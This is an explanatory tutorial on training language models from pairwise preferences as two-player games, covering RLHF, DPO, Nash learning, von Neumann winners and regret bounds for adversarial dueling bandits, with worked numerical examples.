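# Online learning from preferences as a min-max game

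## What are preference data, and what is a saddle point?

Online learning from preferences is a family of methods for training a model on judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one", with new judgements arriving during training. It is best known for tuning large language models, because people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Many of these methods treat training as a game in which one player adjusts the language model to increase some quantity and an opponent adjusts something else to decrease it. Mathematicians call this a min-max problem, and its solution a saddle point. The subject therefore draws on older research on learning from comparisons and on games.

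### Comparisons and scores

A pairwise comparison starts with a prompt x, such as a request to summarise a news article, and two responses, y and y'. A judge, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one. Judges can disagree about the same pair, so the thing to learn is the preference function P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that y beats y' for prompt x. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y. Exactly one response wins, so P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1, and a response compared with itself gets 1/2. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a common way to handle ties, which is to give each response half a point. On average, this is the same as choosing the winner by tossing a coin.

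We can estimate P by the share of comparisons that y has won, but this estimate can be imprecise when there are few comparisons. Suppose y wins 60 of 100 independent comparisons. A standard 95% interval (from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the value of P) runs from about 46% to 74%. This includes 50%, so we cannot yet tell which response is better. With 600 wins in 1,000, the interval narrows to about 56% to 64%, and we can conclude that y is better.

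A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Such a rule is called a policy, written π. To compare two policies, we draw a response from each and average the preference function over the draws. If judges prefer y to y' 70% of the time, a policy that produces each of them half the time has a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 probability of beating a policy that always produces y'.

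Most practical systems add an assumption about where preferences come from. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every response has a score r(x, y), which the language-model literature calls a reward, and preference depends only on the difference of two scores:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The assumption is convenient because it replaces a table of all pairs with one number per response, but it also restricts which preferences are possible. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A has to beat C 88% of the time. The preferences of real populations may not follow this rule, and majorities can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

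### The usual pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of turning comparisons into a better language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three stages. Developers start by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of responses from that model, ask people to label the winner y_w and the loser y_l of each pair, and fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score for a prompt and a response. Fitting means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is small when the network scores winners well above losers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises

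average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from the start of the process. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. A larger weight β penalizes π more for moving away from π_ref.

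The penalty is there to keep the policy close to the reference policy, because the reward model was trained only on responses like the reference policy's and its scores become unreliable elsewhere. A policy that maximizes those scores without the penalty can end up producing responses far from anything people would like. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

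If the policy can be any probability distribution, the penalised problem has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

(The prompt is omitted to save space, and ∝ means "proportional to".) The best policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward and then divided by the total, Z, so that they sum to one. Suppose there are only two responses, a common one with reward 0 and a rare one with reward 1, which the reference policy produces 80% and 20% of the time. With β = 0.5, the best policy produces the rare response 65% of the time. With β = 5 it does so only 23% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. At β = 0.5, a policy that always gave the rare response would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.80, leaving it slightly worse off than the reference policy.

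Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula to write the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The resulting loss is a function of the policy's own probabilities, so developers can train the language model directly on labelled pairs, much as they would train a classifier, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

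### Offline, online and adversarial data

The same loss can behave quite differently depending on where the comparisons come from. Offline data are a fixed collection that someone gathered once, before training. DPO in its original form uses data of this kind. Online data come from the policy in training: it produces two responses, a judge compares them, the policy changes, and the next pair comes from the changed policy. (Learning theorists use "online" more broadly, for any setting in which data arrive one piece at a time and the learner must act before seeing the next piece.)

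Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated this difference by training policies with one loss, a squared loss on log-probability ratios called IPO, and changing only the source of the responses. On four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, the online version generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Its best result was also higher on all four, though only slightly on two. If anything, the comparison favoured the offline version, because the researchers pooled its results over many training settings but kept the online settings fixed.

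This is surprising because the judge in the online runs was a preference model trained on the same offline comparisons, so the online policies had no extra human information. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including that online data cover more kinds of response and that offline responses are worse, but neither of these convincingly accounted for the gap. Offline training did improve with data that resembled the starting model's own output, which is close to what an online method collects in its first steps. The experiments used a simulated judge instead of people, and the models were not the strongest even in 2024, so the size of the effect may differ with human judges and stronger models, but sampling probably still matters.

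Adversarial data come from a source that may be trying to make the learner do badly. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) describes a setting in which the environment fixes a sequence of preference functions in advance, one for each round, which need not resemble each other. In each round the learner picks two items and finds out only which one won. The setting is also useful when there is no real enemy, as in the paper's example of film recommendation, where tastes shift by the hour, because a guarantee against the worst possible sequence covers any shift that actually happens. Online sampling is separate from adversarial judging, since a policy can generate its own responses whether the judge stays the same or changes every round.

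### Games and saddle points

A two-player game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Comparisons between two players' responses have this form when each player's payoff is its win rate. If one player's response wins 70% of the time, the other's wins 30%, and the total is always 1.

In a slightly richer example, a model chooses between a brief and a detailed answer, while an opponent chooses whether an expert or a novice reads it. The model's payoff is the reader's chance of approving the answer, and the opponent's payoff is one minus that. The numbers are invented.

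| Chance of approval | Expert reads | Novice reads |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Detailed answer | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Suppose first that each side must settle on a single option. If the model commits first, its best choice is the detailed answer, which guarantees it 0.5. If the opponent commits first, it picks the novice, and the model gets 0.7. Moving second therefore improves either side's result by 0.2, and no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side can always do better by switching.

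A mixed strategy removes the problem. It is a probability distribution over options, from which the player draws at random, so a policy is a mixed strategy over responses. If the model gives the brief answer a quarter of the time, its chance of approval is 0.6 whichever reader the opponent picks. If the opponent picks each reader half the time, the chance is also 0.6 whatever the model writes.

This pair of strategies is a saddle point, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays put. Formally, if the model chooses p to maximise f(p, q) and the opponent chooses q to minimise it, then (p°, q°) is a saddle point when

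f(p, q°) ≤ f(p°, q°) ≤ f(p°, q) for every p and q.

In a constant-sum game, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium. There may be several saddle points, but they all have the same payoff, called the value of the game (here 0.6).

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a saddle point exists in every constant-sum game with finitely many options, provided that the players may mix. An equivalent statement is that the order of commitment stops mattering:

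max over p of min over q of f(p, q) = min over q of max over p of f(p, q).

In the example, the values 0.5 and 0.7 from the fixed choices both become 0.6. Without some such condition, a min-max problem may have no saddle point and so no equilibrium. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives the function f(x, y) = (x − y)², where one player chooses x to minimize the value, the other chooses y to maximize it, and both numbers lie between −1 and 1. If the maximizer goes first, the minimizer can match y and the value is 0. If the minimizer goes first, the best choice is x = 0, and the maximizer then picks −1 or 1, which makes the value 1.

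Algorithms only get near a saddle point, so there has to be a way to measure the distance that remains. Comparing the current payoff with the value of the game does not work. Suppose the model always gives the detailed answer and the opponent still picks each reader half the time. The payoff is 0.6, exactly the value, and yet the opponent could send every answer to the expert and push it down to 0.5. The duality gap catches this. It takes the most the maximising player could get against the opponent's current strategy and subtracts the least the opponent could hold it to:

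gap(p, q) = max over p' of f(p', q) − min over q' of f(p, q').

In this example, the gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. If it is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by switching. When two policies compete under a preference function, both players have the same options, so *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) assigns a gap to a single policy by letting it play both sides. If A and B are the only responses and judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, "always B" has a gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and "always A" has a gap of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

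The last definition is regret. For a learner that acts over many rounds, regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Orabona introduces the idea with a guessing game. In each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared error. Suppose the numbers are 1, 0 and 1, and the learner first guesses 0.5, then guesses the average of the numbers it has seen. Its guesses are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, for a total loss of 1.5. Guessing 2/3 every time would have given a total loss of 0.67, so the regret is 0.83.

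That looks poor after three rounds, but Orabona shows that this strategy's regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, however the adversary picks the numbers. Over 1,000 rounds that is at most 0.032 per round. A learner is called no-regret if its regret per round against every fixed choice shrinks to zero or below. Regret compares the learner only with a single fixed choice, which may itself do badly if the adversary is harsh enough.

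When a learner compares two items in each round, regret has to account for both choices. A common definition, according to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, assumes that some item is best and averages how far its win rate against each chosen item exceeds one half. If the best item would beat one choice 60% of the time and the other 80%, the regret for that round is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Comparing the best item with itself adds no regret but gives the learner no information, so exploring means accepting some regret.

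### Three possible opponents

When the maximising player is a language model, researchers have put three different things on the other side.

- **Another policy:** in the game that Munos and colleagues study, the opponent searches for the policy most likely to beat the model, and the model's best defence is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against every rival, known as a von Neumann winner.
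- **A reward model:** in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), the opponent looks for scores that still fit the recorded comparisons reasonably well but put the policy in a bad light.
- **An adversary over the data:** in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) the opponent picks the most damaging preference function from a set around the assumed one, while in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) it picks a distribution over the weights given to goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

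## How do pairwise preferences become a two-player game?

When the opponent is another policy, the preference function is all we need to write down the game. One player chooses a policy π and the other a policy π'. If P(π ≻ π') is the first player's chance of winning, averaged over prompts and responses, the objective is

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

Munos and colleagues train language models towards this objective and call the approach Nash learning from human feedback. It is harder for a policy to hold up against every rival than to beat one fixed model, because it might beat a single model by exploiting that model's weaknesses.

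Both players have the same options, so if one commits to a policy, the other can copy it and win half the time. The first player therefore cannot guarantee a win rate above 1/2 when committing first. If the second player commits first, they cannot hold the first player's win rate below 1/2. By the minimax theorem, the order of commitment does not change the value of the game, so the value is exactly 1/2.

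Both players can therefore use the same policy. If π° guarantees the first player the game's value, then P(π° ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every π'. Since P(π' ≻ π°) = 1 − P(π° ≻ π') ≤ 1/2, a second player using π° limits the first player's win probability to at most 1/2. So the pair (π°, π°) is a saddle point, and π° is a von Neumann winner. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one model can train against itself, so developers don't have to keep two large models in memory.

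### A cycle of three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with these (invented) preferences:

| Chance that row beats column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A policy that always gives the same response therefore loses to some rival. The von Neumann winner is a mixture that gives A with probability 2/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 4/7. Its win rates are:

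- against A: (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6)/7 = 0.5
- against B: (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3)/7 = 0.5
- against C: (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.5)/7 = 0.5

A rival that mixes responses gets an average of these results, so it can't do better than half either.

In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, meaning how far the winner's probability of being preferred exceeds one half. If B beats C by a margin of 0.2, C beats A by 0.1, and A beats B by 0.4, the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 4. C gets the most weight because A beats B by so much that a small amount of A offsets C's losses to B, so the mix can include a lot of C, the only response that beats A.

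Giving each response a single score leads to a different answer. The average win rates against the other two responses are 0.65 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.45 for C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks the responses by these averages, with A first. The fitted scores are 0 for A, −0.55 for C and −0.69 for B, which imply that A beats C 63% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. A policy that maximised these scores without a penalty would always produce A, and would lose to C in 60% of comparisons.

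### From voting theory to language models

Swamy and colleagues trace the idea to work on voting by Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984), where the options are candidates. Voting theorists call the winning mixture a maximal lottery.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík et al., 2015) brought this solution to machine learning and named it the von Neumann winner. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner compares two options per round, as a search engine does when it mixes two rankings of documents and records which ranking's results people click. Most earlier work had assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time, which our three responses lack. A von Neumann winner always exists, and it coincides with the Condorcet winner when there is one. The paper also extended the game to policies by treating each policy as one option in a much larger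 game and averaging its results over contexts such as search queries. With prompts as the contexts, this gives the objective above.

They considered two other ways of choosing a winner. The Copeland winner is the option that wins the most contests, but in our example each response wins exactly one. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate, which is A. Both can change when copies of an existing option are added. Suppose the data contained six paraphrases of A that judges treated as equivalent. C's average win rate against the other seven responses would then be 0.557 and each paraphrase's would be 0.543, so C would become the Borda winner even though the judges' preferences were the same. The von Neumann winner would split A's 2/7 among the paraphrases. This matters for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

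Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model's score summarises how a response did against the others in the training data, so it depends on which responses those were. They instead train a preference model, which takes both responses as input and estimates P directly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its estimate for a pair doesn't depend on how often other pairs appeared. In simulated control tasks, Swamy and colleagues sampled several attempts from one policy and rewarded each with its win rate against the others.

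### What the KL penalty changes

In practice, developers want the policy to stay near the reference policy, for the same reasons as in RLHF. The regularised game charges both players for moving away:

P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The second penalty has a plus sign because the second player is minimising. The game is still symmetric, so its value remains 1/2 and both players can use the same policy. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one saddle point, whereas the game without a penalty can have several.

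To find the saddle point, hold the opponent π' fixed. The first player then faces the RLHF problem, with a response's win rate P(y ≻ π') in place of its reward. The best reply therefore has the form we already know, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/β). At the saddle point the opponent uses the same policy, so we can set π' = π and take logarithms:

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y ≻ π)/β + constant.

The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Many papers write the win rates P(y ≻ π) for all responses together as Pπ. The equation has π on both sides, so it is a fixed-point problem, and we generally need an algorithm to solve it.

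For our three responses and a reference policy that gives each of them a third of the time, the solutions are:

| Penalty weight β | A | B | C | Best single response against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.308 | 0.326 | A wins 59.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.434 | 0.148 | 0.418 | A wins 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.306 | 0.134 | 0.560 | C wins 50.4% |
| No penalty | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.571 | All three win 50% |

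With β = 1, the policy leans towards A, as the fitted score does, and for much the same reason. A heavy penalty keeps the opponent close to the uniform reference, and A has the best win rate against a uniform opponent. C is useful against opponents that play A often, which the heavy penalty prevents. As β falls, the opponent can play A more, so C becomes more valuable, and it overtakes A when β drops below about 0.091.

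A larger β usually makes the saddle point easier to reach, but it also moves the saddle point. Running the algorithm for longer at β = 1 brings the policy closer to (0.366, 0.308, 0.326), and never to (2/7, 1/7, 4/7). The 50% guarantee changes too. Because the value of the regularised game is 1/2, a rival's win rate against the solution π is at most

1/2 + β × [KL(rival ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

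So a rival can beat π more than half the time only by moving further from the reference policy than π does. That may satisfy a developer who trusts the reference policy, but it is a weaker guarantee than the name "von Neumann winner" suggests.

### Are human preferences cyclic?

The case for the game depends partly on how badly scores misrepresent preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and the penalty is negligible, the game and ordinary RLHF lead to the same response, the one with the highest score. Even then, as Munos and colleagues point out, the two objectives can favor different policies when the choice of policies is limited. Suppose one policy always gives a response with score 0, while another gives a response with score 5 in 30% of cases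 and −1 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average score (0.8) but wins only 49% of comparisons, because once a response is well ahead, a larger lead barely raises its chance of winning.

Scores fail more seriously when majority preferences form a cycle. Liu and colleagues require only that a score rank the majority's choice higher in every pair, which is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry assumption. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a score exists if and only if majority preferences contain no cycles. Cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

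How often cycles occur depends on the population. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Language models can produce an enormous number of responses, but the proof assumes that people form their rankings independently and that every response has at least some fixed chance of beating any other in a given person's ranking. Real response sets include gibberish that almost nobody would prefer to a good answer. A cycle among poor responses also does no harm if one good response beats them all. Liu and colleagues show that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but under the same assumptions.

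Whether individuals have cyclic preferences is a separate question, which Munos and colleagues describe as long-standing, dating back to the psychologist Amos Tversky's work in 1969, and don't try to settle. Our example does require some judges with cyclic preferences. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in a population of consistent people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Ours add up to 2.2, so at least a fifth of the judges must agree with all three. A judge might do this by focusing on accuracy in one pair and on tone in another.

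The 2024 paper *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* created cyclic test data from existing ratings of responses by switching criteria between pairs, comparing one pair on honesty, say, and the next on helpfulness. Because it created these cycles deliberately, the data can be used to test whether a model can represent cycles, but not to estimate how often annotators produce them.

The evidence is more direct when the judge is a language model, as it often is in online training. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare items within four sets of 50: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested a condition that Bradley-Terry and similar models imply, which is that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher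 of those two rates. All seven models violated it by more than sampling noise could explain, even when the prompt wording and item order were held fixed. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, it is a violation for A to beat C only 70% of the time. Some of the violations they found were full cycles, in which C tends to beat A. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking, although one ranking was enough for some models and tasks.

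So we have good reason to doubt that a single score can represent the judges' preferences, but less evidence about how often human majorities cycle over responses a language model would realistically give. I expect the frequency of cycles to vary a lot between, say, arithmetic and poetry.

### Is a random answer acceptable?

A von Neumann winner may be random, and each user sees only one draw. In our example, one user in seven gets B, although 90% of judges prefer A to B. A developer might reasonably refuse to show anyone B. A policy that gave A with probability 2/7 and C with probability 5/7 would still win at least 47% of comparisons against every rival. That is three percentage points below the von Neumann winner's guarantee, which may be acceptable in order to avoid showing people B.

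Defenders reply that always giving one response can be worse. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports an experiment in which preferences over three colours form a cycle. The model trained towards a maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with RLHF always named the same, arbitrary colour. Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is more stable. In their example, the combined preferences of three types of people form a cycle. If the share of one type rises from just under a third to just over a third, the reward-maximising policy switches from always giving one response to always giving another, whereas the equilibrium probabilities barely change.

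Swamy and colleagues argue that randomising avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy. In their motivating example, raters are evenly split between two options, and a small error in the reward model makes the policy always choose the same one. But the game without a penalty has the same weakness. At an exact tie every policy is a von Neumann winner, and if the estimated preference is 51%, the only von Neumann winner always chooses the majority's option. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, the equilibrium is random only when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one, the policy always chooses it, even when the majority preferring it is narrow.

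It isn't always obvious that the majority should decide. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labelers rank three responses 1, 2, 3, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the equilibrium always gives it. Response 1 has the best average rank, so RLHF picks it. Liu and colleagues count this against RLHF, but response 1 is everyone's first or second choice, while response 3 is the last choice of two labelers in five, so someone who wants to avoid bad outcomes could prefer response 1. A Stackelberg version of the game, in which one player commits to a response and the other sees it before replying, removes the need to randomise. In our A, B, C example, the first player would choose A.

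### What a 50% win rate leaves out

Winning half the time is a relative standard. It doesn't show whether the available responses are good or whether the judge is right, and it counts slight and strong preferences equally, as one win each.

Suppose 60% of people value response X at 0.9 and Y at 0.5, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. Each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with the difference in value multiplied by 5, so people choose more reliably when the difference is larger. X then wins 53% of comparisons, so the equilibrium always gives X, even though its average value is 0.54 and Y's is 0.70.

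Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad this can get. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. If b is the multiplier (5 in the example), and there are plenty of comparisons, Nash learning has a distortion of at most

(b/2) × (1 + exp(−b))/(1 − exp(−b)).

For b = 5 this is about 2.5, so the policy gets at least 39% of the best achievable average. No method can guarantee a better ratio when each person supplies only one comparison. For large b, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least roughly twice as large, and it can grow exponentially in b when the policy has to stay near a reference.

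This is probably defenders' best reply. Comparisons lose much of the information about how strongly people feel, and Nash learning makes the best use of what remains. But the result assumes that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same b. It also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that Nash learning does better on a typical dataset.

The guarantee also averages over people. In the X and Y example, the 40% minority would prefer Y to the policy's answer almost every time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that when two equally large groups want opposite things, a policy that treats everyone alike satisfies half of them on average, while one that knows each user's group can satisfy everyone. Its method keeps the preference game but requires the policy to win at least half the time, on average, within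 every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, the best single policy for that group achieved 1.28 times the average value of Nash learning, but only 1.08 times that of the group-aware policy. The improvement depends on knowing which groups a user belongs to, both in training and when the model answers.

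## What can a learner guarantee when an adversary sets the preferences?

Our examples so far have used a fixed preference function, but judges' tastes can drift, and a developer may switch judges partway through training. The most cautious assumption is that an adversary chooses the preferences. Some guarantees still hold in that case, and we can use the mathematics behind them to find a von Neumann winner when preferences are fixed.

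The adversarial setting of Saha and colleagues has K possible responses and T rounds, and the adversary fixes a preference matrix P_t for every round t in advance. This adversary is called oblivious, while one that reacts to the learner's past choices is called adaptive. In each round, the learner chooses two responses and sees only which one won. A fixed but unknown preference function is the special case in which all the matrices are equal. Corrupting some of the labels is a more limited attack.

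No learner can keep up with preferences that change arbitrarily, so the guarantees limit regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice. That choice can still lose often. Suppose A always beats B in odd rounds and B always beats A in even rounds. A learner that always chooses A loses to B in every even round, but it has no regret because B beats A only half the time.

### Hedge

It is easiest to start with a learner that sees the whole matrix after each round. The standard algorithm for this case is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. It starts with equal probabilities for all K responses. After round t, each response y has a gain g_t(y) between 0 and 1, such as its win rate against that round's opponent, and Hedge updates the probabilities by

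π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η g_t(y)).

The step size η controls how strongly the learner reacts to each round. In the three-response cycle from the last section, A, B and C have win rates of 0.600, 0.433 and 0.467 against a uniform opponent. With η = 0.03, one update raises A's probability from 33.3% to 33.4%.

Whatever the gains are, Hedge's regret is at most

(ln K)/η + ηT/8.

To prove this, give every response a weight of 1 at the start and multiply it by exp(η g_t(y)) in each round. Let G* be the best response's total gain and G the learner's expected total gain. The best response ends with a weight of exp(ηG*), so the total weight is at least that large. Each round also multiplies the total weight by the average of exp(η g_t(y)) under the learner's policy. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most exp(η × the learner's gain + η²/8). The total weight started at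 K, so

exp(ηG*) ≤ K exp(ηG + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound. The first term is the cost of not knowing at the start which response is best, and the second is the cost of reacting to each round. They are equal when η = √(8 ln K / T), and the bound is then

Regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2).

The proof assumes nothing about how the gains arise, so it also covers an adaptive adversary.

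### From low regret to a von Neumann winner

Now suppose that the preference function P is fixed and Hedge plays against its own current policy. The gain of y in round t is P(y ≻ π_t), and the learner's own gain is P(π_t ≻ π_t) = 1/2. If its regret is at most R, then for every response y,

P(y ≻ π_1) + … + P(y ≻ π_T) − T/2 ≤ R.

Let π̄ be the average of the T policies. Playing against π̄ is the same as playing against one of them picked at random, so dividing by T gives

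P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + R/T.

A rival policy is a mixture of responses, so it can't do better against the average policy π̄ than the best single response does. No policy therefore beats π̄ by more than R/T, and π̄ approaches a von Neumann winner as R/T shrinks. For K = 3 and T = 10,000, Hedge's regret is at most 74.1, so the shortfall is at most 0.0074. This means π̄ wins at least 49.26% of comparisons against any rival, and its duality gap is at most 0.0148.

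Dudík and colleagues credit Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire (1999) with the general result that suitable no-regret learners reach a saddle point by playing each other. Two self-play methods for language models, SPO and SPPO, build on the same idea. But the guarantee applies to the average policy, and the final policy π_T may be far from any von Neumann winner.

The argument also holds only if P stays fixed. If the matrices change, Hedge still guarantees that no single response would have beaten the sequence of policies π_1, …, π_T by more than R/T on average, but a single response may beat the averaged policy π̄ by more than that. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time for the first two thirds of a long training run, and then always prefer B. Over the whole run, they prefer B 60% of the time. Hedge chooses A almost every time until about 80% of the way through, because it takes B that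 long to make up A's early lead. So π̄ chooses A about 80% of the time, and B beats π̄ in about 58% of comparisons if we average the judges' preferences over the whole run.

### When the learner sees only who won

In a real comparison, the learner sees which response won but learns nothing about the other pairs. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they chose. Exp3, the bandit version of Hedge, fills in the missing gains with estimates. It divides the gain it observed by the probability of making that choice and records zero for everything else. If it gives a response 10% of the time and the response wins, it records a gain of 10. These estimates are right on average but noisy, so learning takes longer.

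Exp3 learns from a numerical reward for one choice, but a comparison involves two choices. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) proposed a fix called sparring. Two bandit learners each pick a response, a judge compares the responses, and the learner whose response wins receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0.

We can see why this works by adding the two learners' regrets. Suppose each has regret of at most R, and take any fixed response y. Then y would have won at most R more comparisons against the right-hand learner's choices than the left-hand learner did. The same is true with left and right swapped. One learner wins each comparison, so together they win all T comparisons. This means y would have won at most T + 2R comparisons against all 2T choices, a win rate of at most 1/2 + R/T. This is the self-play bound again, with the two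 learners' combined wins replacing the policy's 50% win rate against itself.

*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) quotes an expected regret of order √(2KT ln K) for Exp3. If we treat that as the exact bound, the shortfall for K = 3 and T = 10,000 is 0.026, compared with 0.0074 when the learner sees the whole matrix. Exp3 would need 12 times as many rounds to reach 0.0074, or 4K times as many in general.

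Ailon and colleagues called sparring a heuristic when they used it with algorithms designed for fixed rewards, because each learner faces an opponent that is also learning. They worried that the two learners might get stuck on poor choices together, and only conjectured that this doesn't happen. In their simulations with six options, sparring had lower regret than the four other algorithms in all 16 scenarios. They also stated, without including a proof, that sparring inherits the guarantees of its two learners if these are designed for adversarial rewards. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, later found a learner that makes sparring optimal up to a constant factor both when rewards are fixed and when an adversary changes them. The learner doesn't need to know which is the case. Both papers assume that every option has a numerical value in each round, which rules out preference cycles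 within a round.

### Adding prompts

Dudík and colleagues don't make that assumption, and their contexts can stand for prompts. The learner has a finite list Π of policies, each of which maps every context to one of K actions. In their algorithm, Sparring Exp4.P, the two learners are copies of Exp4.P, a relative of Exp3 that keeps a weight for every policy on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret against the best policy on the list is

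O(√(KT ln(|Π|/δ))),

where |Π| is the number of policies and O(·) hides a constant factor. The bound holds even if an adversary picks both the contexts and the preferences. If the rounds are instead independent draws from a fixed distribution, averaging the weights over m rounds gives a policy whose win rate against every policy on the list is at least 1/2 − ε/2, with ε = O(√(K ln(|Π|/δ)/m)).

The bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, but the algorithm's running time and memory are proportional to the number itself. With 100 prompts and 10 possible responses to each, there are 10^100 policies. The natural logarithm of this is about 230, so the number of comparisons would be manageable, but no computer could store a weight for each policy.

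Dudík and colleagues also give two algorithms that avoid the list. Both use a subroutine that finds the best policy given the loss of each action in each context, which is roughly what training a classifier does. The algorithms first compare random pairs, then compute an approximate von Neumann winner from the results and use it for the remaining rounds. Their time and memory grow only with the logarithm of |Π|, but their regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. The analysis also assumes that rounds are drawn at random, so its guarantees don't cover an adversary.

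### Why Borda regret is harder

Saha and colleagues instead measure regret against a benchmark, the response with the highest total Borda score (average win rate against the other responses) over all rounds. The regret in a round is the benchmark's score minus the average score of the two chosen responses. They chose this benchmark because it always exists, whereas requiring a Condorcet winner in every round would force the adversary to keep favouring the same response.

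Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, has an expected regret of at most

6 (K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

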